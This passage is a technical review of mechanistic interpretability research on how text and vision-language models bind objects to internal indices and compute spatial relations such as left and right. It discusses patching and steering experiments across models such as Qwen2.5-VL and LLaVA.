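Researchers first found such indices in models that process only text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave the language model LLaMA-30B short passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, called binding IDs, to the two members of each pair. For a country a in pair k, the formula is

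vector = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) depends only on whether the pair came first or second. The names have a similar formula. To find Bob's city, the model looks for the country whose ID matches Bob's.

If this is right, swapping the IDs of France and Thailand should make the model answer Bangkok when asked about Alice. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over many passages, then added it to one country's vector and subtracted it from the other's. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

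| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping both sets of IDs restored the original pairs, so the edits change which items go together without damaging the items. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. Changing the position codes to swap the places of the two names or the two countries also made little difference, so the model matches items by ID rather than by their position in the text.

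The IDs partly transfer between tasks. In a test with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, the researchers erased the model's IDs and replaced them with IDs measured on the same task or on other tasks. The model scored 88% with IDs from the same task, 71% with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes, and 47% with IDs from short biographies.

Even in text, models use other mechanisms besides binding IDs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by order works well for items near the beginning or end of a passage but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on a lexical mechanism, which looks up an item through its partner, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item.

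Language models can also use abstract variables in sequences of steps. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found three kinds of attention head in Llama3-70B. Suppose the model has to continue the pattern "cup plate cup, fork spoon fork, lamp vase". Early heads convert the words into roles, such as A B A. Middle heads predict that the next role is A, and late heads retrieve the word in that role, "lamp".

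### Three stages in a vision-language model

Assouel and colleagues looked for a visual counterpart by giving the model captions that describe all but one of the objects in an image and having it describe the remaining one. Suppose the image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption is "In this image there is a red square and a". The researchers call the indices position IDs. If L is the ID of the left object and R is the ID of the right one, they propose that the model completes the caption as follows.

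1. At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads match the description to the square's patches and copy the ID L to the caption.
2. At the last word, ID selection heads use the fact that the caption has already covered L to produce R, the ID of the missing object.
3. Also at the last word, feature retrieval heads use R as a query. It matches the keys of the circle's patches, and the heads bring back "blue" and "circle".

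In Qwen2-VL, these heads are mainly in layers 12–16, 18–19 and 20–27 respectively. A similarity analysis found nearly the same order. Vectors at the caption words reflected the positions of the described objects most strongly in layers 14–17. The vector at the last word reflected the missing object's position most strongly in layers 18–21 and its features most strongly in layers 23–26.

The researchers found the selection and feature retrieval heads with two patching experiments at the last word of the prompt, one with the objects exchanged and one with a new object in place of the missing one. To find the retrieval heads, they used the image with exchanged objects again but patched heads at the words "red square". The red square is on the right in that image, so a retrieval head writes R into the caption. The selection heads should then choose L. The model still receives the original image,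 where L refers to the red square, so it should repeat "red" instead of "blue".

A patch that only erased the information about which object the caption had described could also make "red" more likely here, because the model would then have to guess between the two. Single retrieval heads also have small effects. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest mediation scores were roughly 0.2 for retrieval heads, 0.5 for selection heads and 2 for feature retrieval heads.

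Attention patterns provide evidence for the later stages. In an earlier version of the study, Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B four objects and recorded where the heads attended at the last word. The heads that compute the missing object's ID attended mainly to the words describing the previous object in the caption. The feature retrieval heads attended mainly to the patches of the object the model was about to describe.

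### Editing the indices

To test the stages in more realistic scenes, Assouel and colleagues rendered 200 images with two differently coloured animals in settings such as a beach or a museum. They tested seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. For each set of heads, they averaged the outputs for objects with the same ID and used the averages to change one ID into another:

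new output = old output + α (average for the new ID − average for the old ID),

where α sets the strength of the edit. If the caption is "There is a red dolphin and a", changing the selected ID to the dolphin's should make the model describe the red dolphin again. For the feature retrieval heads, they edited the queries instead of the outputs.

The edits worked in more than 79% of cases for every model and all three kinds of head. The researchers tried many values of α and numbers of heads and reported the best combination, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical success rate.

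They also edited the image side of the match. A model asked for the colour of the square should find the square's patches through their keys. They swapped the IDs in the square's and circle's keys but left the values, which carry the colour, unchanged. The heads should then look at the circle and return "blue". In the earlier version, which used four objects and Qwen2-VL-7B, this edit worked in 93–99% of cases when applied to layers 21–28, but was far less effective in the layers before 21. The patches therefore carry an index that the late heads use to find them, and this index works for shapes of any colour.

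IDs from the caption task also transfer to a spatial question. Assouel and colleagues asked models for the colour of the object directly above, below, left or right of a named one. They added the average caption-task ID for the correct object's place to the output of the selection heads. Accuracy improved in five models, while the other two were already near their maximum.

This shows that the two tasks share a mechanism for retrieving an object from its place, but not how a model works out that place from "left of the square", because the edit sets the place directly.

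The same heads seem to matter for counting. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 2,560 heads in its language model, setting the 250 highest-scoring heads to zero reduced counting accuracy to 0%. Accuracy stayed close to 70% when the 500 lowest-scoring heads were set to zero instead. But the prompt required the model to list every object before giving the total, so losing the heads that retrieve colours could spoil the list even if the model doesn't use those heads to count.

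### Place in the image or place among the objects

An ID for the object on the left could mean "column 3" or "leftmost object". Assouel and colleagues distinguished these two meanings by using blocks of four objects in different parts of a three-by-three grid. In the diagram below, each letter is an object and each dot is an empty cell.

```
First image     Second image
A B .           . . .
C T .           . P Q
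. . .           . U S
```

The caption for the first image leaves out T, so the selection heads produce T's ID. The researchers patched this ID into the run on the second image, whose caption leaves out both P and S. P is in the same grid cell as T, while S, like T, is at the lower right of its block. The model should describe P if the ID encodes absolute position, and S if it encodes relative position within the block.

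The Qwen models clearly favoured the relative answer. LLaVA-1.5 favoured it less strongly, which the researchers suggest could be due to its different position codes or its much smaller training set. Kelly Cui and colleagues found a similar mixture. The encoder's strips contained both absolute and relative position, while the record the language model builds contained almost only relative order.

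### Spatial IDs at the words for objects

Kang and colleagues asked about the positions of two objects, such as whether a dog is left or right of a cat, and looked for position information at the words "dog" and "cat". They patched different groups of tokens between a photograph and its mirror image, one layer at a time. Exchanging the image patches changed the answer in early layers but not in late ones, while exchanging all the text tokens changed it in late layers but not in early ones. Exchanging only the words for the objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. This suggests that position information passes from the image patches to the object words, and then to other text tokens.

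To isolate the position information, they placed rendered objects in the cells of a four-by-four grid over photographic backgrounds. They recorded the vector for each object's word with the object in each cell, subtracted the word's average over all 16 cells, and averaged the result over objects:

spatial ID(i, j) = average over objects of [word vector with the object in cell (i, j) − that word's average vector].

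For example, suppose one coordinate of the vector for "cup" takes the values 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 as the cup moves across the four columns, and the same coordinate for "plate" takes the values 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6. Subtracting each object's average (5.3 for the cup and 2.3 for the plate) leaves −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 in both cases, so the remainder depends on the place and not on the object.

In the middle layers, the spatial IDs formed a rough four-by-four grid when the researchers plotted them along a horizontal and a vertical axis. The vector for the word "left" lay closer to the leftmost IDs, and the vector for "right" lay closer to the rightmost. The IDs also appeared when the researchers only asked the model whether the objects were present, so the model records position even when the question doesn't require it.

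These IDs are the location vectors that Kang and colleagues added to object words. Adding them reversed a median of about 64% of left/right answers, against 29.5% for random vectors. The edits were large because the researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the word's own vector. The comparison also favours the IDs, because they chose the layers where the IDs worked best and tested the random vectors at those same layers.

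A more specific control compares words in the same question. The researchers extracted IDs from the object words or from the words "left" and "right", then added them to either group of words. The table shows how often each edit steered the answer.

| Model | Object-word IDs added to object words | Object-word IDs added to "left" and "right" | IDs from "left" and "right" added to object words |
|---|---|---|---|
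| Qwen 3B | 81% | 48% | 51% |
| Qwen 7B | 72% | 48% | 39% |
| LLaVA 7B | 46% | 26% | 31% |
| LLaVA 13B | 48% | 15% | 19% |

Most of the information is therefore at the object words, but some is at other words. Kang and colleagues attribute the remaining effects to attention, which spreads information to neighbouring words.

The same IDs also affect answers about other spatial relations. Moving one object's ID away from another's made the model more likely to answer "far" and less likely to answer "near". Moving it between the IDs of two other objects made the model more likely to say the object was between them. In LLaVA, horizontal edits did not affect answers about above and below, and vertical edits did not affect answers about left and right. The two axes were less separate in some of the other models.

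Colour words may carry spatial IDs too. In another test, two objects stayed in place but traded colours between two runs, and the model was asked the colour of one of them, such as a backpack. Swapping the vectors for "backpack" between the runs had no effect, as expected if the word holds only the backpack's place. The answer did change when the vectors for the colour words were swapped in the middle layers. Kang and colleagues suggest that each colour word carries the place where that colour appears, and that the model matches it to the backpack's place. This would closely resemble how models match binding IDs in text.

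### Objects that share features

The model can use an index only if it first finds the correct object, which is harder when objects look alike. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that models identify objects and their features much less well when objects are crowded together or share features.

A compositional code predicts this kind of error. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarities between Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors for coloured shapes with those expected under each kind of code. The correlation was 0.93 for a compositional code and 0.63 for a conjunctive one. When the model had to find a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared one feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T.

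Many partial matches can together receive more attention than one exact match. Suppose each matching feature adds 2 to an object's attention score, so the green T scores 4, a green L scores 2 and a red X scores 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, or about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Among ten red Xs, the green T receives 54.6/64.6, or 85% of the attention. Among ten green Ls, it receives only 54.6/128.5, or 42%. Under a conjunctive code, the Ls would also score 0. Earlier researchers had trained the Molmo models to point to objects one at a time, and Haputhanthri and colleagues argue that this helps because it limits competition for attention.

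Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, measured the overlap directly. They computed a concept vector for each combination of colour and shape by averaging the visual tokens from images of that object alone and subtracting the overall average. They first checked that models use these vectors. In images with several objects, they replaced the component along one concept vector with the same amount of another, for example to turn a red square into a blue triangle. The edit counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and left a third object unchanged. It succeeded in 78% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 75% in Gemma-3-12B and 36% in InternVL2.5-8B.

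Directions from probes trained to detect the same objects succeeded in at most 2% of cases, another sign that a probe can rely on differences the model doesn't use.

Savietto and colleagues then asked the models whether a given coloured shape was present among 2 to 40 objects. For each image, they found the distractor whose concept vector was most similar to the target's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. When a distractor was similar to the target, models tended to miss targets that were present and report targets that were absent.

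These correlations come from groups of trials with similar values, which hides variation between single trials. Displays with more objects are also more likely to contain a close match, so the number of objects may explain part of the effect. The study examined only the vectors that enter the language model and did not trace any heads, so it connects errors to overlapping features but not to a particular stage of indexing.

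Assouel and colleagues made that connection by comparing harder and easier images. In the harder images, four objects use every combination of two colours and two shapes, so each object shares its colour with one other object and its shape with another. In the easier images, no two objects share a colour or a shape. The vectors reflected object positions less accurately in the harder images, both at the caption words and at the last word.

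To test whether poor IDs cause the errors, they averaged the selection heads' outputs for each place over easy images the model had answered correctly, then inserted these averages while the model processed hard images. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much of the accuracy gap between easy and hard images the edit closed.

| Model | Easy images | Hard images | Hard images with inserted IDs | Gap closed |
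|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The gains are evidence that faulty IDs cause some binding errors. Assouel and colleagues make the stronger claim that binding failures can be traced directly to these mechanisms, but the edit leaves at least half of the gap in every model. An imprecise average ID could account for part of the rest, especially in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which makes many errors even on easy images. The model may also fail after selection, when it uses a correct ID to retrieve features from patches that resemble one another.

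### Depth and misplaced indices

Spatial IDs have a horizontal and a vertical axis but no separate axis for depth. When Kang and colleagues changed the height of an object's ID in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model's answers about both height and depth changed. IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely, which is the opposite of the common shortcut that higher objects are farther away. These results support the conclusion that this model mixes height with depth, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its comparison of word vectors pairs "above" with "behind" in the text and with "front" in the figure caption.

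An ID can also encode the wrong position for an object. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B, the researchers read the horizontal positions of two objects from the IDs at their words and compared the difference between these positions with the true difference. On questions the models got wrong, the difference read from the IDs deviated more often towards the wrong order. The later layers therefore seem to have used the positions they received, at least on many of these questions.

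The two models may go wrong at different points. Kang and colleagues blurred either the object in question or other parts of the photograph. Blurring other parts affected LLaVA more when its answer was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that the encoder had not located the object properly. LLaMA did not show this difference, so its errors may arise when position passes from the patches to the words. Inserting correct IDs at LLaVA's first layer raised its accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4%, while LLaMA gained only about 1% from its best insertion, which was in the middle layers. LLaMA was more accurate to begin with, so it had less room to improve.

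Training can strengthen the IDs. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on synthetic images, with an extra reward when the ID at an object word matched the object's true position. After 3,200 steps, the model scored 91% on COCO-spatial, compared with 85% after the same training without the extra reward.

### Is an index only a copied position code?

The encoder's position code supplies most of the information about left and right in the Qwen models. One could therefore argue that an index is just this code, which attention copies to wherever the language model uses it, and that calling it a symbol adds nothing.

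Kang and colleagues give a derivation that supports the sceptic. Suppose the vector of the patch at place p is a sum of its content s(p), a position code ψ(p) multiplied by a fixed matrix P, and a small remainder. Suppose also that the word "cup" attends almost entirely to the patch that shows the cup, at place p\*. If W combines the head's value and output matrices, the word receives W times that patch's vector. Subtracting the average over all places removes the word's own meaning and the cup's appearance, and leaves

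spatial ID(p\*) ≈ W P (ψ(p\*) − average ψ).

On this account, a spatial ID is a linear transformation of the position code. In three models, a linear map from three components of that code explained 85–90% of the variation in the spatial IDs, and a map from two components explained 46–61%.

A good fit doesn't prove copying, though. The researchers measured the fit on the same places they had used to find the map. Position codes and spatial IDs also both change gradually across the image, so a quantity the model computed from scratch, such as "how far left", would fit well too.

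Assouel and colleagues reply that the position code alone does not imply the rest of the mechanism. The code does not make the patches of one object share an index, or create heads that retrieve an ID, select another and use it to fetch features. They also edited the patch keys before the language model applied its rotary code, so the edits did not work by changing that code.

The edit to the keys doesn't rule out the encoder's position code, which is already in the visual tokens when they reach the language model. It also doesn't show that an object's patches share one index. The researchers added the same average difference to all of the object's patches, which could redirect attention even if each patch kept its own code.

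The selection stage is harder to explain as copying, because it produces R when given L in the caption. The grid results are also hard to explain this way. T and P occupy the same cell, so a plain copy of the position code would lead from T to P, but the Qwen models favoured S. Some step in these models therefore re-expresses position relative to the other objects. The preference for relative position is weaker in LLaVA-1.5, where a copied code remains a plausible explanation for much of the index.

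Kang and colleagues also found similar IDs for time in LLaVA-Video, a video model that gets the video's length and number of frames as text and has no separate code for time. But the frames still arrive in order, and the language model's position code marks that order.

The sceptic is therefore at least largely right about where the information comes from, but a copied position code could still work as an index. An index only has to pick out an object independently of its features, as the indexes in Pylyshyn's theory of human vision do, and a position code can do that in a still image.

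Assouel and colleagues leave open whether the design of transformers, in particular their separate queries, keys and values, makes such indices likely to develop. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) addresses a related question in text by training models from scratch on abstract sequences. Symbolic mechanisms developed whether or not the architecture favoured them, and training data mattered more than architecture. Models that saw few words and few rules relied at first on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. It is not known whether this also holds for images.

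### One path through the model

The studies find indices in several places, and the two main ones give them different names.

| Place | Name | Layers | What the index does there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that describe an object in a caption | Position ID | 12–16 in Qwen2-VL | Records which object the caption has covered |
| Words for the objects in a question | Spatial ID | A band of middle layers | Gives the position of each object |
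| Last word of the prompt | Position ID | 18–19 in Qwen2-VL | Specifies the object to describe next |
| Keys of the image patches | Position ID | 21–28 in Qwen2-VL | Lets late heads find that object's features |

These could be stages of one path, in which position information starts in the patches, passes to the words that name the objects, and reaches the last word, where the model uses it to look up features in the patches again. Position IDs at the caption words and spatial IDs at the question words are probably the same thing, since in the middle layers both bring an object's position to the words that name it.

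Kang and colleagues found that exchanging image patches no longer matters in late layers, whereas Assouel and colleagues found that attention heads in late layers still read from the patches. The difference probably comes from the questions the models were given. Once the object words hold both positions, a model can answer "left" without returning to the image, but it has to return to the image to answer that the missing object is blue.

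They also describe the index differently, as a cell in a fixed grid or as a position relative to the other objects. The method for extracting spatial IDs can't distinguish the two because it averages over every placement of a second object. When an object is in the leftmost column, the second object is to its right in 12 of 15 placements and never to its left, so "column 1" and "left of the other object" nearly coincide in the averages.

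The link between object words and the last word still needs a direct test on a spatial question. An experimenter could change the spatial ID at "fork", check whether the vector at the last word changes to match, and then restore the original vector there. If the original answer returned, the ID's effect would have to pass through the last word at that layer. A similar test could trace which earlier tokens carry the effect there.

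## Locating the step that turns positions into a relation

Once the words "fork" and "plate" carry an index for their object's place, the model has two positions but not yet a relation. Suppose the fork is in column 1 of a 12-column grid and the plate in column 4, counting from 0. Subtracting the reference's column from the target's gives 1 − 4 = −3 (left) if the question asks about the fork, but 4 − 1 = 3 (right) if it asks about the plate. The computation can take the form

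score = s(fork) · x(fork) + s(plate) · x(plate),

where x is an object's column and s is +1 for the target and −1 for the reference. No fixed weighting of the two columns gives the right sign for both questions, so the model has to combine each position with a role.

### Three candidate mechanisms

In an explicit comparison, the model uses both positions and both roles, as in the formula. In a single-object readout, it uses only the target's position and answers "left" if the target is in the left half of the picture. In a lookup, the encoder's output already marks the fork as the leftmost object, and the language model finds the target's mark and turns it into a word.

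All three answer correctly when the objects are on opposite sides of the midline. The table shows their answers when both objects are on the same side.

| Mechanism | Columns 1 and 4: fork? | Columns 1 and 4: plate? | Columns 7 and 10: fork? | Columns 7 and 10: plate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit comparison | left | right | left | right |
| Single-object readout | left | left | right | right |
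| Lookup | left | right | left | right |

On such pictures, the single-object readout gets exactly one of the two questions right. The comparison and the lookup always give the same answer, so only an internal edit can tell them apart. If an experimenter overwrites the plate's column with 0 and leaves the fork's unchanged, the comparison gives 1 − 0 = 1 and the answer becomes "right", but the lookup still reads "leftmost" from the fork and returns "left".

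*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Kelly Cui and colleagues, describes a mechanism close to the lookup, in which the language model directly uses the object layout in the encoder's output. But a lookup can't be the whole mechanism. The encoder processes the image without the question, so its output can't indicate which object is the target. In a row of three objects, the mark "middle" doesn't determine the relation, so the language model would have to compare two marks instead of two columns.

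### Errors that survive a swap

A model that ignores which object is the target and which is the reference should give the same answer when the two are swapped. Enhao Cui and colleagues swapped them in CV-Bench questions that three models had answered wrongly, and 64–93% of the wrong answers stayed the same. Because the swap reverses the correct answer, these repeated answers were right for the swapped questions. In the remaining cases, the models got both versions wrong, as they would if they had the order of the objects backwards. Random guessing would leave half of the wrong answers unchanged, so 64% is weak evidence of a systematic failure and 93% is strong evidence.

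A preference for one word explains some of the left/right errors. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 93.2% of the wrong left/right answers matched the model's answer to a blank image, compared with 62.5% of the correct ones. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (65.8% and 49.9%). There was no gap in InternVL3-2B, or in any of the three models on above/below questions, so a default answer doesn't explain those errors.

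The swap test alone can't distinguish a single-object readout from a failure to locate the objects or to attach the relation to the right one. But a model using a single-object readout would repeat its answer after the swap only when both objects are in the same half of the image. Sorting the errors by whether the objects share a half would test for this readout. InternVL3-2B is the most likely model to use one, given its response to the half-grid shift of its position code.

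Other models show a similar weakness. Song and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9% of What'sUp questions correctly, but only 81.0% correctly both before and after a role reversal. If its accuracy on the reversed questions is also 88.9%, then for about 70% of the questions it gets wrong, it gets the reversed version right.

### Coarse positions before the relation

A comparison doesn't need precise positions, because the sign of 1 − 4 stays negative even if both columns are off by one. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much precision models need. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL to give the coordinates of a box around each object in 614 photographs from What'sUp and, separately, to choose the relation between the objects from four options. They scored each box by its overlap with the true box (the area the two share divided by the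 total area they cover) and averaged the success rate over overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

The results for relations come mainly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which chose the right relation for 96.1% of photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 24.8%, no better than guessing, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 40.2%.

Liu and colleagues replaced one object's visual tokens with an average token computed from other photographs, just before the tokens entered the language model. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

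| Tokens replaced | Target box | Reference box | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and a one-token margin | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and a one-token margin | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

The model could no longer draw the box but still got the relation right. Liu and colleagues conclude that relations depend on the coarse layout around objects rather than their exact boundaries. Replacing the margin tokens as well lowered relation accuracy further, leaving it two to five points below the score after replacing the same number of random tokens.

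This doesn't show that the model can do without the objects' positions. Background tokens near an object also encode its position, as in the strips that Kelly Cui and colleagues found, so the edit left much of that information intact. Each edit also removed only one object. A readout that uses only the target's position would still work without the reference, and a model that has only the reference's position might predict the target's side from the rest of the picture.

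In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, position became readable before the answer did. Linear probes identified the row and column of image tokens best at about layer 10 of the language model. To find when the answer appears, Liu and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the last prompt token at every layer. Accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply after layer 19, to about 97%. The probes read the position of every image token, including background, so they don't show when the model locates the fork. The logit lens detects only answers in the format of the final layer, so the relation may exist earlier in another format.

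Liu and colleagues also blocked attention to the objects' tokens, four layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this hurt box drawing most in layers 16–23. Relation accuracy depended on these layers and on several earlier groups. Blocking attention in all layers at once hurt both tasks the most, and more than blocking attention to random tokens did. So the model uses the object tokens to judge the relation, but no narrow band of layers is essential.

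To find the attention heads involved, the researchers used software to remove the target from copies of photographs. They then patched activations from the original run into the run on the edited copy, one head at a time. The heads that best restored Qwen2.5-VL-7B's relation answers were in layers 16–20. Only two of the top ten were also among the top ten for drawing boxes. But switching off the box-drawing heads also greatly lowered relation accuracy, so the two tasks seem to share information about the objects.

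These heads may not perform the comparison. Removing a fork from the picture removes its identity as well as its position, so a head that encodes only the fork's presence could also restore the answer. The small overlap between the two sets is also partly expected, because one task outputs coordinates and the other outputs an answer word.

Liu and colleagues describe a staged process in which the model first links the words to rough regions of the image (coarse grounding) and then derives the relation between the objects. They don't regard precise localisation as necessary for every answer.

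### Heads with spatial labels

Other researchers start from a list of mental functions and look for the heads that serve each one. In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide 1,142 spatial questions into 3,759 subquestions, which human annotators checked. Each subquestion has labels from a list of eight functions, two of them spatial. For the statement "The dog is facing the horse", one subquestion is where the dog is relative to the horse (spatial perception), and a later one is whether the dog's direction points towards the horse (relational reasoning).

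Ma and colleagues recorded the output of every head while a model answered the subquestions. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from these outputs and scored each head by its contribution to the prediction. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 9% of heads scored above 0.001 across the eight functions, and fewer than 1% did so for either spatial function. Ma and colleagues conclude that spatial heads are especially scarce and that this limits spatial reasoning, although four of the six other functions also had fewer than 1% of heads above that threshold.

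Suppressing the heads for spatial perception lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the matching subquestions from 80.0% to 57.7%. On VSR, a benchmark of true-or-false statements about photographs, the score fell from 62.5% to 21.8%. A model that had lost only its spatial ability could still guess right about half the time, so the suppression must have damaged something more general, perhaps the ability to give a usable answer. The control with random heads is also hard to interpret, because for several models suppressing random heads left the score identical to two decimal places.

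The paper reports a gain of over ten points from "activating" latent spatial heads, but this gain comes from changing the input. After Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the objects and the researchers added boxes and masks to the image, InternVL3-2B's score on spatial perception rose from 61.4% to 71.8%. In two other models, more heads scored as spatial after this change, but an outside model had already found the objects. Strengthening the heads directly helped much less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 1.9 points on spatial perception and 1.3 points on VSR, or two to three of the 200 questions.

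*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, trained a separate probe for each head and function. Fewer than 7% of heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 90% accuracy, and 18% of the heads with a label served more than one function. The labels didn't reliably predict how suppressing the heads would affect other tasks. Suppressing the heads for "high-level visual reception" lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 54% to 7%, but the same edit left Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 55%.

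The two studies also show how much the labels depend on which functions the researchers list. Jiang and colleagues had no spatial category and grouped position with colour, shape and size under low-level vision. The same head could therefore count as a low-level vision head in one study and a spatial head in the other, even though it computes the same thing. The classifiers also pick out any head whose output differs between types of question, which could include a head that is active whenever the model writes "left". A label taken from human psychology therefore describes when a head is active, and further tests are needed to establish what it computes. Both teams acknowledge that eight predefined functions may be too few and that they did not examine the MLPs.

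### Where the roles enter

Song and colleagues separated positions from roles by changing one at a time. They swapped the two objects' places either in the scene (a location swap) or in the question (a role reversal).

They patched groups of tokens between such pairs in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. After a location swap, the tokens that restored the original answer shifted from the image tokens to the object words in the middle layers and to the last token in the late layers, much as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. After a role reversal, patching the image tokens had no effect, because they come before the question in the sequence and the question can't influence them. Patching the object words and the last token did restore the answer. The language model must therefore assign the roles after it receives the image.

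To follow the positions to the object words, Song and colleagues defined a score

m = (h(target) − h(reference)) · v,

where h is the vector at an object's word, minus the average for objects of that appearance, and v points from the average vector for "left" to the average for "right". If the fork's vector has a value of −2 along v and the plate's has 1, then m is −3 when the fork is the target and 3 when the plate is. Inserting image tokens from the swapped scene moved m towards its value for that scene. It also reversed 51–69% of answers, depending on the model, averaged over all layers.

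They then edited the object words directly, swapping the location indices of the fork and the plate. At the most effective layer, 75% of answers flipped in LLaVA, 94% in InternVL and 88% in Pixtral. Random directions of the same length had a much weaker effect.

The object words therefore hold the information a subtraction needs, but the researchers do the subtraction when they compute m, and the model may do something else. Exchanging the indices doesn't show that the model subtracts either, because it changes the positions of both the target and the reference, so a single-object readout would also reverse its answer. The behaviour of the best models is better evidence against a single-object readout. Five of the ten vision-language models made no errors on the drawn scenes, even after location swaps and role reversals. Some of these scenes contain three objects in a row, where a readout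 of the middle object's position would fail.

An object's role in the question, as target or reference, has its own direction. Song and colleagues took the vector at an object's word when it was the target and subtracted the vector at the same word when it was the reference. They averaged this difference over many objects and two question forms, "Is the fork to the left or right of the plate?" and "Relative to the plate, is the fork on the left or right?" The second form mentions the reference first, so the average doesn't just reflect the order of mention. Differences measured on new scenes pointed in nearly the same direction. Shifting the vectors at both words towards the opposite role weakened the preference for the correct answer more than shifting them in random directions did, mostly in early and middle layers.

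Strengthening the role direction made the models somewhat more consistent. The table shows how often they answered What'sUp questions correctly both before and after a role reversal. The directions were learned on drawn scenes.

| Model | Image, before | Image, after | Text description, before | Text description, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 70.6% | 73.9% | 52.2% | 54.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 96.1% | 96.6% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
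| Pixtral | 69.1% | 72.3% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

The directions transfer from drawings to photographs, but adding the same vector to every question leaves most of the inconsistent answers in place. Either weak role signals cause only some of these answers, or using one vector for every question is too crude a correction.

A token that contains both a role vector and a position vector doesn't yet contain the product that the formula requires. A later component has to use the role to set the sign of each position. For example, one attention head could find the word with the target role and copy its position to the last token, while another copies the reference's position with the opposite sign. Adding the two would give the difference between the positions, so the model wouldn't need a separate component for subtraction. This is only a conjecture, because Song and colleagues patched whole token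 vectors, not single heads.

### Reading the relation from the question

The last token could get the positions from the image tokens or from the question's tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* tests this in Qwen3-VL-4B by putting conflicting information in the two sources. At every layer, the researchers replaced the vectors of all text tokens except the last with vectors from a run on a different image. For spatial relations, the answer matched that other image in 98% of drawn scenes and 91% of photographs. For object naming, it did so in 0% and 3%. The last token therefore gets an object's identity mostly from the image tokens and a relation mostly from the question's tokens.

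In the drawn scenes, one shape is always in the centre, so the other shape's position is enough to determine the relation without a comparison. For relational questions, the model still sent the information through the text tokens. When a question asked for the position of a single shape, the information took the direct route, and the answers followed the image every time. In photographs, the information took the text route for single-object questions too (90%).

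When the researchers gave the model a noise image but inserted the text tokens from a run on the real photograph, it still chose the right relation in 94.9% of cases. By then, the text tokens contain all the information needed for the answer. That information could be two positions and their roles, or the relation already computed.

Blocking routes gave less clear results. Preventing the text tokens from attending to the image lowered relation accuracy on photographs by 34.9 points, but preventing the last token from attending to the text lowered it by only 1.5. The last token may have received the information through special formatting tokens, which the block didn't cover, or directly from the image. For naming objects, blocking the direct route the model normally uses did no harm, because the information could still travel through the text.

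Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested at which layer the position encoded at an object's word starts to affect the answer. They asked ten models which quadrant of the picture an object was in, which doesn't require comparing objects. They then added the difference between the average vectors for two quadrants and measured how much more often this moved the answer to the intended quadrant than adding a random vector did. The edit had almost no effect in the shallowest layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it worked best at layer 16 of 28, where it moved the answer to the intended quadrant 16 percentage points more often than the random vector did. In InternVL3-8B, on a second set of photographs, the effect peaked at layer 12 for edits at the object's word and at layer 20 for edits at the last token.

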